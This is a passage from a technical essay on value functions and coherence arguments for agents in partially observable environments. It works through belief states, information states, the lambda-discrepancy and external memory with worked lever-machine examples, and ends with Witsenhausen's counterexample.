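Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, give a different reason. Their agent has a limited memory, an agent state $z$, and they compare a critic that receives $z$ alone with one that receives both $s$ and $z$. Each critic is a weighted sum of given features. For both, they derive an upper bound on the error that includes terms for the finite amount of training, for the limits of the features and for a mismatch between two sampling distributions.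 The critic without the state has one more term, which comes from aliasing. Let $D_t$ be the distance at step $t$ between the belief given the full history and the belief given only $z$, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The extra term is an average, over the situations that the agent visits, of the expected value of

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\big(D_0 + \gamma^m D_m + \gamma^{2m} D_{2m} + \dots\big).$$

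The discount factor $\gamma$ gives less weight to later steps, and each update uses $m$ steps of actual reward. Suppose the agent sees crossed wiring and then forgets it. The probability of "crossed" is 1 given its full history but only 0.3 given its agent state, so the distance is 0.7. If $z$ retains everything relevant to the state, the term is zero.

A second error term of this kind appears in the bound for the policy itself, and it also vanishes when the critic has the state. But Lambrechts and colleagues note that a different term, for how well the policy's features can fit the critic's output, may be larger with the state than without. Both results are upper bounds, so having fewer terms in one doesn't prove that learning is faster. The comparison is with a critic that lacks the state, so it doesn't justify using a critic that has only the state.

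If the agent acts only on its memory $z$, a critic that is given the state $s$ doesn't need the rest of the history $h$. Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*, prove that $V^\pi(s,z) = V^\pi(s,h)$ in this case. The next action depends on the history only through $z$. The next state and observation depend on the history only through the current state and that action, and the next memory is computed from $z$, the action and the new observation. By induction, the future has the same distribution given $(s,z)$ as given $(s,h)$. The critic can therefore use the actor's memory, so it doesn't need a second network to summarise the history. It still needs the state, because two histories can produce the same memory but end in different states.

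They tested this with a simulated drone that has ten seconds to come within 20 cm of another drone, guided by a small camera image. One arena was open and the other had a wall with a gap in it. Over 20 runs per critic in each arena, the critic that used the actor's memory learned faster than the one with its own summary of the history, and ended with a return at least as high. But the critic that used only the state, which is flawed in theory, did equally well in the open arena and only slightly worse in the one with the wall.

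Louette and colleagues explain this by the size of the bias, which is small when the state contains nearly all the information about what the agent has seen. That seems plausible. A fourth critic, which received the state, the current observation and the previous action, failed to learn in either arena. They take this as confirmation that memory matters, which is less convincing because the state-only critic had no memory either and learned well. Something else must have caused the failure, perhaps the difficulty of learning from images.

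Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that biased state values can ruin learning when an agent must seek out and remember information, but may hardly matter otherwise.

### One action for several states

If the policy is memoryless and each observation depends only on the current state, $V^\pi(s)$ is well-defined, because the state then fixes the probability of every action. It can still be biased. Baisero and Amato give an example with a good state, which always produces the observation "good", and a bad state, which produces "good" or "bad" with equal probability. The state never changes. The agent repeats whatever it last observed as its action, and earns 1 each time the action is "good". With even odds at the start, one observation of "good" raises the probability of the good state to 2/3, and the average of the state values is

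$$\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\gamma} + \frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{2(1-\gamma)} = \frac{5}{6(1-\gamma)}.$$

The true value is higher by 1/6. The state values are calculated for an agent that is about to receive a new observation, which would be "good" with probability 5/6. This agent has already seen "good", so it is certain to earn 1 on this step.

A more serious problem for coherence is that we can't maximise these values state by state. If we write each policy's value from the straight machine first and from the crossed one second, pulling left gives $(1,0)$, pulling right gives $(0,1)$, and tossing a coin gives $(0.5,0.5)$. No policy is at least as good as all the others from both states. An MDP always has such a policy, which here would give $(1,1)$, and Wentworth's definition of optimality relies on this because it requires a policy to be best from every state. When the panel is closed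 and the prizes are unequal, no policy meets that definition. We can only ask which policy is best on average, which depends on the starting belief. Pulling left is best if $p$ is above 0.5, and pulling right is best if it is below.

Anderson and Montúfar (2026), in *The Value Function Semi-Algebraic Set in POMDPs*, describe the set of value functions that memoryless policies can achieve in infinite-horizon discounted problems. Earlier work had shown that when the agent sees the state, this set is a union of polytopes, so its sides are flat, and changing the policy in just one state moves the value function along a straight line. When the state is hidden, the set is semi-algebraic (defined by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities), and its boundary can be curved. They work out the smallest interesting case, with two states, two actions and two observations. The polynomials factor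 into linear terms if the observations reveal the state, which makes the boundary straight lines. With noisy observations this factorisation generally fails, and parts of the boundary are arcs of hyperbolas.

The curves appear because an agent that changes its response to one observation changes its behaviour in several states at once. For example, suppose the agent pulls a lever twice, getting A if it pulls the correct lever both times and B otherwise. The panel is blank both times, so a memoryless agent that also ignores the time pulls left with the same probability $q$ on each pull. Its value is then $q^2$ on a straight machine and $(1-q)^2$ on a crossed one. As $q$ goes from 1 to 0, these pairs of values trace a curve from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ that lies below the straight line between those points and passes through $(0.25,0.25)$ at $q=0.5$.

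A curve of this kind can trap a learning algorithm. With $p=0.7$, the expected value is

$$0.7\,q^2 + 0.3\,(1-q)^2,$$

which is lowest at $q=0.3$ and rises in both directions. An algorithm that improves the policy in small steps will reach $q=1$, worth 0.7, if it starts above 0.3. If it starts below, it ends at $q=0$, worth 0.3, and no small change will improve on that. With the panel open, the agent can adjust its behaviour for each wiring separately, and small steps lead towards the best policy from any starting point where both levers have some chance.

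Anderson and Montúfar looked for such traps in randomly generated problems with 4 to 12 states, 2 to 4 actions and 2 or 3 observations. For each problem, they ran a gradient method from 50 random starting points, then did the same for a copy in which the agent saw the state. Rewards were between 0 and 10 per step and the discount factor was 0.9, so no policy could be worth more than 100.

The gap between the best and worst of the 50 results averaged between 6 and 27 with hidden states, depending on the size of the problem, and 0.3 or less with visible states. Between 10% and 37% of runs fell clearly short of the best one with hidden states, compared with at most 5% with visible states. Letting the policy use a few past observations narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The gap exaggerates the typical loss because it depends on the single worst run, but that doesn't explain such a large difference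 between the hidden-state problems and their visible copies.

### When one value per observation is enough

We could assign a value to each observation instead of each hidden state. This works in some problems if we choose the right value. Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach (2026) illustrate this in *Commit to the Bit* with a corridor of $k$ positions that all look the same. An agent outside can go left, which ends the episode with a reward of $-1$, or go right into the corridor. Entering and each further step give a reward of $-1$, and leaving at the far end gives $k$. An agent that keeps going right gets a total reward of 0, so it should go right.

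Inside the corridor, the remaining reward is 1 at the first position, 2 at the second, and $k$ at the last. One proposal, which Eberhard and his co-authors trace to a 1994 paper by Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, is to value "being in the corridor" at the average over the positions, $(k+1)/2$. Now suppose that going left earns 1 instead of costing 1. The agent should go left, because the corridor still only breaks even. But if it uses the average, it expects $(k+1)/2 - 1$ from entering the corridor, which is more than 1 when there are more than three positions, so it wrongly enters.

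The right number is the value at the entrance, which is 1. One can learn it without seeing the positions. An agent that always goes right spends equal time at each of them. From $k-1$ of the positions, the next step costs 1 and leaves it in the corridor, and from the last it collects $k$ and leaves. The value $v$ of the corridor therefore satisfies

$$v = \frac{k-1}{k}\,(-1+v) + \frac{1}{k}\,k,$$

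and the solution is $v=1$ for any length.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action from experience, doesn't find this number if the agent can pick a new action at every step. The agent's position when it tries "right" then depends on what it tried just before, so the estimate for "right" includes the effects of other actions. In Committed Q-learning, Eberhard and colleagues change one line of the algorithm so that the agent can pick a new action only when the observation changes. In simulations with 1,000 random seeds, the committed version quickly learned to walk through the corridor, while the ordinary one made no progress even when the corridor was very short.

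The entrance value is well defined if the agent always enters a group of identical-looking states at the same state or with the same probabilities over states. Eberhard and colleagues call such problems quasi-Markov. The closed machine is quasi-Markov because the wiring always has a 0.7 chance of being straight when the agent arrives. The values to learn are 0.7 for left and 0.3 for right.

Their main theorem covers a wider class of problems, called rewire-robust. Suppose a route that used to lead to one hidden state now led to another of the existing entry points. A problem is rewire-robust if every policy that is best after such a change is also best in the original problem. Committed Q-learning then converges to the best memoryless policy with probability 1, provided that every episode ends, the agent keeps trying all its actions, and the size of the updates shrinks at a suitable rate.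 Earlier guarantees required all states that look alike to have the same optimal value for each action, which the corridor doesn't satisfy. Rewire-robustness is sufficient but not necessary, so the algorithm may also succeed in problems without it.

In some problems, no single number works. Eberhard and colleagues give a small abstract example, and we can build a similar one from the machine. Suppose there are two garages. All machines in the first are straight, all those in the second are crossed, and every panel is closed. The agent starts outside the first garage with probability 0.7 and outside the second with probability 0.3. It can see which garage it is at, but forgets once it is inside. It may instead stay out and take a prize worth 0.5.

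The best memoryless policy is to enter the first garage, stay out of the second, and pull left at any machine. This is worth $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.85$. But if the agent decides whether to enter by the value of standing at a blank panel, that value must be above 0.5 at the first garage and below 0.5 at the second. An agent that remembered which garage it had entered could enter both and get A every time.

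## Restoring value functions for an agent that remembers

An agent needs its own memory to remember which garage it entered, and the agent in *a simple toy coherence theorem* has none. In a footnote, Wentworth suggests adding a memory separate from the state, so that a choice can depend on all previous states, as a step towards deriving a Bayesian agent. When the state is hidden, the agent can instead remember its observations and actions, which make up the history $h$.

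### Dynamic programming on histories

Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate information state for approximate planning and reinforcement learning*, treat each history as a state of an MDP. If an agent with history $h$ takes action $a$ and observes $o$, its next history is $(h,a,o)$, and the probability of this depends only on $h$ and $a$. We can therefore work backwards from the end as before:

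$$V(h_T) = \sum_s \Pr(s \mid h_T)\,u(s), \qquad V(h_t) = \max_a \sum_o \Pr(o \mid h_t, a)\, V(h_t, a, o).$$

A policy that picks a maximising action at every history is optimal. The agent now averages over hidden states before it chooses, so the calculation does not rely on knowledge the agent lacks.

In the garage problem, "first garage, entered, blank panel" and "second garage, entered, blank panel" are different histories. Each is worth 1, because the agent can pull left in the first garage and right in the second. Staying out is worth 0.5, so the agent should enter both garages. This policy is worth 1, compared with 0.85 for the best memoryless policy.

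We can compute these values without knowing how the agent chose its past actions, because the history already contains those actions. This was not true of values for single observations, as in the corridor example.

An agent with perfect recall, which never loses information it once had, also gains nothing from acting at random. Sinha and Mahajan explain this with Kuhn's theorem from game theory. For such an agent, randomizing at each step is equivalent to picking one deterministic policy at random at the start and following it. The value of the random policy is therefore an average of the values of deterministic policies, and the best of those policies is at least as good as the average.

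### From histories to beliefs

Histories get longer at every step, but many of them leave the agent with the same belief state $b$. The belief is enough to compute the expected final value, and it also gives the probability of each next observation. Bayes' rule then produces the next belief, $b^{a,o}$. Beliefs are therefore the states of another MDP, with

$$V_t(b) = \max_a \sum_o \Pr(o \mid b, a)\, V_{t+1}(b^{a,o}).$$

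Baisero and Amato's objection to state values relied on policies that act differently after two histories with the same belief $b$. The value of such a policy may not be a function of $b$, but the optimal value always is, because the best an agent can achieve depends only on its belief and the time left.

For the closed machine, let $b$ be the probability that the wiring is straight. With A worth 1 and B worth 0, pulling left is worth $b$ and pulling right is worth $1-b$, so at the last step

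$$V(b) = \max(b,\; 1-b).$$

The graph is a V, with its lowest point of 0.5 at even odds. At $b=0.7$ it gives 0.7.

Now suppose that a mechanic tells the agent how the machine is wired before it pulls, and is right 80% of the time for either wiring. If the agent starts at 0.7, its belief after each report is

$$\text{"straight":}\quad \frac{0.7 \times 0.8}{0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.56}{0.62} \approx 0.90$$

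$$\text{"crossed":}\quad \frac{0.7 \times 0.2}{0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.14}{0.38} \approx 0.37$$

The agent should pull left after the first report and right after the second. Weighting each result by the probability of the report gives

$$0.62 \times \frac{0.56}{0.62} + 0.38 \times \frac{0.24}{0.38} = 0.56 + 0.24 = 0.80.$$

The report raises the expected value from 0.70 to 0.80, so it is worth 0.10, a third of the value of seeing the wiring. An agent should give up a coin for the report if the coin is worth less than 0.10, but not if it is worth more.

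The report has value only because it can change the agent's choice. With a mechanic available, there are four plans. Always pulling left is worth $b$, always pulling right is worth $1-b$, following the mechanic is worth 0.8, and doing the opposite is worth 0.2. The value before the report is therefore

$$V(b) = \max(b,\; 1-b,\; 0.8).$$

If the agent's belief is already above 0.8 or below 0.2, it will pull the same lever whatever the mechanic says, so the report is worth nothing.

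### Why the value function is made of straight lines

Both functions are piecewise linear, meaning their graphs consist of straight segments, and convex, meaning a straight line between two points on the graph never passes below the graph. Smallwood and Sondik (1973), in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, proved that this holds for every POMDP with finitely many steps left and illustrated it with a machine-maintenance problem.

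The reason is that a fixed plan has a definite expected value from each hidden state. Its value at a belief is the average of those numbers, weighted by the belief:

$$V^\pi(b) = \sum_s b(s)\,V^\pi(s).$$

The expected value of a fixed plan is a linear function of the belief $b$. With finitely many steps, actions and observations, there are finitely many deterministic plans, and the agent picks the best one for its belief. The optimal value at each belief is therefore the highest of finitely many straight lines (or flat surfaces, if there are more than two states), so the optimal value function is convex.

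Because the value function is convex, free information never hurts an agent that uses it well. The possible beliefs after a report, weighted by their probabilities, average to the belief before it: $0.62 \times 0.903 + 0.38 \times 0.368 = 0.70$. By convexity, the average value at those beliefs is at least the value at the belief before the report.

With more steps, the value function usually has more pieces. In the tiger problem, an agent with one move left should open a door only if it is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. If it has two moves left and the problem ends as soon as it opens a door, as in a simplified version from MIT, it has eleven possible plans. In two of them it opens a door at once, and in the other nine it listens and then takes one of three actions for each of the two possible roars. Listening once and then opening the door away from the roar is worth $-1 + 0.85 \times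 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -7.5$ at every belief. This is worse than listening twice and never opening a door, which is worth $-2$.

A more cautious plan is to listen, then open the right-hand door if the roar comes from the left and listen again if it doesn't. This plan is worth 7.35 if the tiger is on the left and −16.85 if it is on the right. It is the best plan when the probability of "left" is between about 0.61 and 0.97. Above 0.97, the agent should open the right-hand door immediately, and nearer to even odds it should listen twice. The same holds with the sides reversed, so five of the eleven plans are best for some belief and the agent can discard the other six.

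If the problem never ends, there are infinitely many plans and the value function may be curved. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon* (Sondik, 1978) identifies a class of policies whose discounted costs are still piecewise linear.

### How hard exact planning is

Discarding plans helps, but there are roughly $|A|^{|O|^H}$ of them to begin with, for $|A|$ actions, $|O|$ observations and $H$ steps. This number grows doubly exponentially with the number of steps, and so does the worst-case amount of computation needed to find an optimal policy exactly, according to MIT.

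A cleverer algorithm is unlikely to avoid the difficulty altogether. Subramanian and colleagues note that planning in POMDPs is PSPACE-complete, a result they credit to Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. The complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a fast algorithm for any of them would give fast algorithms for the whole class. Nobody has found one, and few computer scientists expect to. Lecture notes from Polytechnique Montréal describe optimal control under partial observation in general as "typically PSPACE-complete". When the states are visible, however, the backward recursion takes work proportional to the number of steps and transitions.

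These are worst-case results, and many particular problems are much easier. Approximate methods also reduce the computation by calculating values only at a sample of beliefs. For coherence, the results mean that a value function on beliefs can exist but require far too much computation to find, so checking that a policy is exactly optimal may be infeasible even when the beliefs and final values are known.

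### Summaries that are good enough

The belief is often more detailed than the agent needs. It also requires a model of the environment, which an agent that learns from experience may not have. Subramanian and colleagues therefore ask what a summary $z$ of the history must do to replace it. They call $z$ an information state if it meets two conditions for every history and action:

1. The expected reward given $z$ and the action is the same as the expected reward given the whole history and the action.
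2. The probabilities for the next value of $z$ are the same given $z$ and the action as they are given the whole history and the action.

Any information state supports a Bellman equation, the general name for the relation between a value and the values one step later. With reward $r(z,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$, it is

$$V(z) = \max_a \Big[\, r(z,a) + \gamma \sum_{z'} P(z' \mid z,a)\, V(z') \Big],$$

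and a policy that picks the maximising action is optimal among all policies that use the full history. In a problem with a last step, one can prove this by working backwards. Condition 1 ensures that the best last action depends only on $z$. If the value at some step depends only on $z$, condition 2 ensures that its expectation one step earlier does too.

Suppose several mechanics inspect the machine independently, each with 80% accuracy. Each report of "straight" multiplies the odds of straight wiring by 4, and each report of "crossed" divides them by 4. If $d$ is the number of "straight" reports minus the number of "crossed" reports, the odds are $\tfrac{7}{3} \times 4^d$. The agent can forget the reports and keep only $d$, which is an information state. The latest report alone is not an information state. If the second of two mechanics says "crossed", the probability of straight wiring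 is 0.7 if the first said "straight" and about 0.13 if the first also said "crossed", and the agent should pull a different lever in each case.

Condition 2 can be hard to check directly, but it holds if the agent can update $z$ from its old value, the action and the new observation, and if $z$ predicts the next observation as well as the full history does. This test is stricter than necessary. For example, if the mechanics also talk about the weather, $d$ doesn't need to predict what they will say about it.

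The first condition refers to rewards, so a summary that is sufficient for one goal may be insufficient for another. For example, an agent that values A and B equally can forget every report. An observer who wants to infer the final values from a policy cannot assume them when deciding what the agent needs to remember. The belief avoids this problem because it is sufficient for any final values.

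An approximate information state meets both conditions with some error. Let $\varepsilon$ be the error in predicting rewards and $\delta$ the error in predicting the next summary. Each takes the worst case over histories at each step and then a discounted average over steps. If an agent plans as though the summary were exact, Sinha and Mahajan give this limit on what it loses compared with the best policy that uses the full history:

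$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\big[\,\varepsilon + \gamma\,\delta\,\rho(V)\,\big].$$

The term $\rho(V)$ measures how much the computed values vary. If $\delta$ is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, $\rho(V)$ is half the gap between the highest and lowest values. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.9$, and both errors are 0.01, then values differ by at most 10. So $\rho(V)$ is at most 5, and the bound is $20 \times (0.01 + 0.9 \times 0.01 \times 5) = 1.1$. Over a long problem, these small errors could add up to a loss of as much as 11% of the highest possible total, though the actual loss may be much smaller.

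A neural network that compresses the history can be trained to reduce both errors by learning to predict rewards and its own next summary while the agent learns to act. Sinha and Mahajan report that this training significantly improved Q-learning and actor-critic methods on the larger tasks in a set of small grid worlds. It made no measurable difference to an asymmetric actor-critic method, whose critic already had access to the state.

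Predictive state representations, which Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh introduced in the early 2000s, summarise a history without hidden states, using the probabilities of future observations. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, and its prediction is the probability of those observations if the agent takes those actions. For the closed machine, the test "pull left, receive A" has probability $b$, and "pull right, receive A" has probability $1-b$, so the agent can calculate either prediction from the other. In general, a POMDP with $n$ hidden states needs at most $n$ tests, and the prediction for any other test is a weighted sum of their predictions.

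An agent can learn such predictions from data without guessing what the hidden states are. But the predictions cover only observations, and final values may depend on something the agent never sees. If the machine delivered its prize in a sealed box, no test would distinguish A from B. Sinha and Mahajan point out that researchers who study learning usually assume, often without stating it, that the agent observes its rewards.

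### Testing a summary without seeing the state

An agent that doesn't know the hidden states can't check its summary against them. Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, propose a test that compares two estimates of value. Monte Carlo estimation averages the total rewards that followed a situation. One-step temporal difference learning adds the next reward to the estimated value of the next situation, and so assumes that the present situation contains everything relevant from the past. A parameter $\lambda$ interpolates between the two methods, from the one-step method at 0 to Monte Carlo at 1. The lambda-discrepancy is the size of the difference between the value estimates at two settings of $\lambda$.

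Suppose the agent forgets which of the two garages it entered, and its policy is to enter either one and pull left. Monte Carlo estimation gives the first garage a value of 1 and the second a value of 0, which are the actual results. The one-step method assigns 0.7 to the blank panel, because 70% of the machines the agent meets are straight, and then assigns the same value to both garages. The estimates differ by 0.3 for the first garage and 0.7 for the second. If the agent remembers the garage, the two methods agree.

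Allen and colleagues prove that the discrepancy is zero whenever each observation comes from only one hidden state. They also prove that if any memoryless policy produces a nonzero discrepancy, almost all of them do, so an agent needn't search for one that does.

The discrepancy can be zero even when something is hidden. This happens with a single closed machine, where the wiring has the same 0.7 chance of being straight every time. Zero is the right result for a test of memory here, since the agent could treat the machine as a visible one with random prizes and lose nothing. In rarer cases, the discrepancy is zero even though the agent needs memory. Allen and colleagues describe a problem in which the agent sees two colours in turn and must then go up if they belong to the same family and down otherwise. Each colour alone is uninformative, so every observation has an average return of zero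 and the two estimates agree for every policy. Adding almost any random one-bit memory breaks the symmetry and makes the discrepancy nonzero.

The discrepancy can also guide what the agent learns to remember. On several small classic problems, Allen and colleagues adjusted a memory to reduce the discrepancy, then trained a policy that used that memory. Over 30 runs per problem, this brought performance closer to the best policy based on beliefs. For larger problems, they used a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary from step to step. The network produced two value estimates with different $\lambda$, and training penalised the difference between them.

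The four large problems were a game of Battleship with about $2^{100}$ states, a version of Pac-Man with only short-range sensors and about $5^{400}$ states, and two sizes of a task in which a rover samples rocks. Over 30 runs, the penalised network learned faster and ended with better results on all four than the same algorithm with an ordinary recurrent network or with no memory. On the larger rock task, the ordinary agents quickly learned to leave at once for a reward of 10 and never improved on that. But on the small classic problems, an ordinary recurrent network was already nearly optimal, so the penalty made little difference.

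The theorems don't guarantee these gains, because they apply to value estimates that have converged, while the penalty acts on estimates that are still changing. The best settings of $\lambda$ were close to 0 and 1, which is expected if the penalty works by exposing missing memory. No version with two value estimates but no penalty came out best in the search for good settings, which suggests that the second estimate alone did not produce the gains.

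### What memory does to the coherence argument

Defining value over histories gives us a value function again, but Wentworth's test can then no longer detect any inconsistency. The test needs two different positions from which the agent could reach the same X or the same Y. A history contains everything that came before it, so two different histories can never lead to the same later history.

A reader worked through an example of this in the comments on *a simple toy coherence theorem*. An agent can enter a building by the front door or the side door and then go to Prize Room A or Prize Room B. If only the room matters, the agent can't coherently choose A from the front door and B from the side door unless the rooms are equally good. The reader then added the route to the state and gave a bonus of 3 to histories in which the agent went straight ahead. This made the same behaviour optimal,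 because "Room A from the front door" and "Room A from the side door" were now different outcomes. Wentworth agreed with this analysis.

The trick works for any policy. Let the final value of a history be the number of times the agent did what the policy prescribes. These values are not uniform, and following the policy is the best choice from every history. Wentworth's theorem excludes step-by-step rewards, but final values that depend on the whole history reintroduce them, because the final value can be the sum of the rewards at each step.

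To avoid this, final values must depend only on the final environment state, and that state must not contain a full record of the past. Another comment on the post considers whether the real world contains such a record. The laws of physics are reversible, so in principle one could work out from the exact position and speed of every molecule in 2050 whether a person had ever used their little finger. A preference never to use it is then equivalent to an absurdly complicated preference about the world in 2050. The commenter considered this a technicality, because as far as anyone can measure, different routes do lead to the same result. Wentworth replied that real agents cannot observe the state in such detail, and that handling this properly would mostly require moving to POMDPs.

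That reply explains why an agent could not act on such a preference, but an observer who is free to choose $u$ could still use the molecules to justify any behaviour. The observer has to fix in advance which features of the final state, such as the prize, $u$ may depend on. These can't include the agent's own memory, because an agent with perfect recall ends with its whole history in memory.

Restricting the values is still not enough, because an observer could also explain odd behaviour with odd beliefs. Suppose two mechanics report in turn, each with 80% accuracy, and the agent pulls left if they agree and right if they disagree. If we can assign any belief to any history, we can say that after matching reports the agent is certain the wiring is straight, and after conflicting reports it is certain the wiring is crossed. The policy is then optimal for an agent that wants A.

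No starting belief and no unequal values for the prizes make the policy optimal. Unless the agent starts out certain, Bayes' rule makes "straight" most probable after two reports of "straight", less probable after conflicting reports, and least probable after two reports of "crossed". If the agent wants A and pulls right after conflicting reports, it should also pull right after two reports of "crossed", but it pulls left. If it wants B, pulling right after conflicting reports means that it thinks the wiring is at least as likely to be straight as crossed. It should then also pull right after two reports of "straight", but it pulls left there too. An agent that is certain from the start has no reason to change levers.

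There are four possible pairs of reports, counting their order, and therefore 16 deterministic policies. Six are incoherent, namely those that pull the same lever after both kinds of matching reports and the other lever after at least one order of conflicting reports. The other ten are each optimal for some starting belief and some preference between the prizes.

The test is much stricter if we know that the agent starts with a belief of 0.7. Only two policies then pass, one for each preference, and both respond in the same way to "straight, crossed" and "crossed, straight". Those two histories lead to the same belief, so choosing left after one and right after the other would imply that A and B are equally good. Because different histories can lead to the same belief, Wentworth's kind of inconsistency can reappear. If we don't know the starting belief, the agent could have started at even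 odds, and conflicting reports would then leave it indifferent between the levers.

All of this takes the mechanics' accuracy as given. If an agent could believe anything about how the reports relate to the wiring, it might believe that mechanics agree only when the machine is straight. It could then obey Bayes' rule and still pull left whenever they agree and right whenever they don't.

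## Using the environment as memory

An agent that remembers nothing can still use its past if it leaves marks in the world and looks at them later. Wentworth raises this possibility in *a simple toy coherence theorem*. People do this when they put a book by the front door so that they will take it to work. The book is external memory, a part of the environment that an agent changes so that it can read the change later.

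### A lamp on the machine

Suppose the two-lever machine has a lamp that starts dark. At the first step the panel is open, so the agent sees the wiring, and it can light the lamp or leave it dark. The panel then closes. At the second step the agent sees only the lamp, remembers nothing, and pulls a lever. The wiring is straight with probability 0.7, and A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, as before.

An agent that ignores the lamp should pull left, which is worth 0.7. It does better if it lights the lamp when the wiring is straight, leaves it dark when the wiring is crossed, and then pulls left at a lit lamp and right at a dark one. It now gets A from both kinds of machine:

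$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 1 = 1.$$

An agent with perfect recall could do no better.

Backward induction on visible states misses this completely. At the second step the environment state consists of the wiring and the lamp, and in each of the four combinations one of the levers yields A, so

$$V(\text{straight, lit}) = V(\text{straight, dark}) = V(\text{crossed, lit}) = V(\text{crossed, dark}) = 1.$$

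The calculation assumes that the agent will know the wiring when it reaches the levers, but the lamp's only use is to give the agent that knowledge. As a result, lighting the lamp makes no difference to the calculated values. By these values, the agent should leave the lamp dark if lighting it would reduce its reward at all.

Wentworth's test for visible states also gets the best available policy wrong, classifying it as incoherent. The policy pulls left when the lamp is lit and right when it is dark, so it gets A from a straight machine with a lit lamp and B from a straight machine with a dark lamp. The test treats these as opposite choices. A straight machine with a dark lamp never occurs under this policy, but the theorem requires good choices there too.

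There are four deterministic rules for the lamp and four for the levers, so the agent has 16 policies. Two are worth 1, six are worth 0.7, six are worth 0.3 and two are worth 0. As long as the agent thinks both wirings are possible, only four of the 16 are coherent: the two that always get A and the two that always get B. Always pulling left was coherent at a closed panel without a lamp, but it isn't here, because an agent that preferred either prize could have got it every time.

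### Lamps that flip and lamps that cost something

Now suppose that the lamp is unreliable and changes to its other setting with probability $e$ between the two steps. An agent that uses the lamp as before gets A whenever the lamp has not flipped, which is worth $1-e$. It could also ignore the lamp and pull left, or read the lamp the other way round. The best it can do is

$$\max(1-e,\; 0.7,\; e).$$

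If $e=0.1$, this is 0.9. At $e=0.3$ it has fallen to 0.7, and the lamp is no longer any use. To see why, consider what a dark lamp means at that point. The wiring may be straight and the lamp may have flipped, which has probability $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$, or the wiring may be crossed and the lamp may have stayed dark, which has probability $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$. The agent faces even odds and gains nothing by switching levers. If the lamp flips any more often than that, a dark lamp is more likely to come from a straight machine, and the agent should pull left whatever it sees. (Above $e=0.7$ the lamp becomes useful again. One that always flips is a perfect memory for an agent that allows for it.)

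A lamp with $e=0.2$ is worth the same as the mechanic who is right 80% of the time. Once the agent is at the levers, it doesn't matter whether the report came from someone else or from the agent itself a moment earlier.

Next, let the lamp be reliable again, but let lighting it use up fuel worth $c$, which the agent would otherwise still have at the end. It now matters which wiring a lit lamp stands for:

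$$\text{lit means straight:}\quad 1 - 0.7c \qquad\qquad \text{lit means crossed:}\quad 1 - 0.3c$$

The agent should light the lamp for the rarer wiring, so that it loses $c$ less often. This beats ignoring the lamp if $1-0.3c > 0.7$, or $c < 1$. The limit is 1 because the lamp only changes the agent's reward at a crossed machine, where lighting it gets the agent A instead of B, a gain of 1 minus $c$. At a straight machine, the agent leaves the lamp dark and pulls left, as it would without the lamp. If the agent instead lights the lamp for the more common wiring, using the lamp beats ignoring it only if $c$ is below $3/7$, or about 0.43.

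If $c$ is above 1, always pulling left is coherent again for an agent with these beliefs and values. So an observer can't tell whether this policy is coherent without knowing how much the agent would have to give up to leave itself a note.

### What a lit lamp means

When using the lamp carries no penalty, the agent can use "lit" to mean either straight or crossed, and both codes are worth 1. The lamp's meaning is a convention between the decision rule that writes and the one that reads. If the two rules follow opposite conventions, the agent gets B every time. Neither writing nor reading is useful without the other, so a method that improves one decision rule at a time may never find a policy that uses the lamp.

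An observer who overlooks the second step can easily mistake the convention for a preference. Under one code the lamp is lit on 70% of days, and under the other on 30%. If the observer lets final values depend on the lamp, the agent using the first code seems to prefer the lamp lit and the other seems to prefer it unlit. But both agents want A and don't care whether the lamp is lit.

One way to tell whether the agent uses the lamp as a note or values a lit lamp for its own sake is to change the later step. Suppose lighting the lamp carries a small penalty and the panel now stays open while the agent pulls. An agent that used the lamp as a note no longer needs it and should stop lighting it, whereas one that values a lit lamp for its own sake will keep lighting it if that value outweighs the penalty.

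The code isn't always arbitrary, though. If a lit lamp reduces the agent's reward, an optimal agent lights it for the wiring it considers less likely, so an observer can learn something about the agent's beliefs from the code. The agent should also use "lit" for the less likely wiring if a lit lamp sometimes burns out but a dark one never lights up by itself, because then fewer of its notes are at risk.

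### Witsenhausen's counterexample

Control theorists have studied a continuous version of this problem since 1968, when Hans Witsenhausen published what became known as his counterexample. Two controllers share a goal and act one after the other. The first sees a number $x_0$, which comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and adds $u_1$ to it. The second sees the result through noise and subtracts $u_2$:

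$$x_1 = x_0 + u_1, \qquad y = x_1 + v, \qquad x_2 = x_1 - u_2,$$

where $v$ is normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They want to minimise

$$J = k^2\,\mathbb{E}[u_1^2] + \mathbb{E}[x_2^2].$$

The first controller observes without noise but incurs a penalty for every move. The second can move without penalty, but it has to guess $x_1$ from a noisy reading $y$, and its best guess is the average value of $x_1$ given $y$.

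Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025), in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, explain that dynamic programming doesn't apply here because the second controller doesn't observe what the first one observed. We can equally think of the pair as one agent that forgets $x_0$ after its first move. If it remembered $x_0$, the problem would be trivial, because it could leave $x_0$ unchanged at the first step and subtract it at the second, for a total cost of zero.

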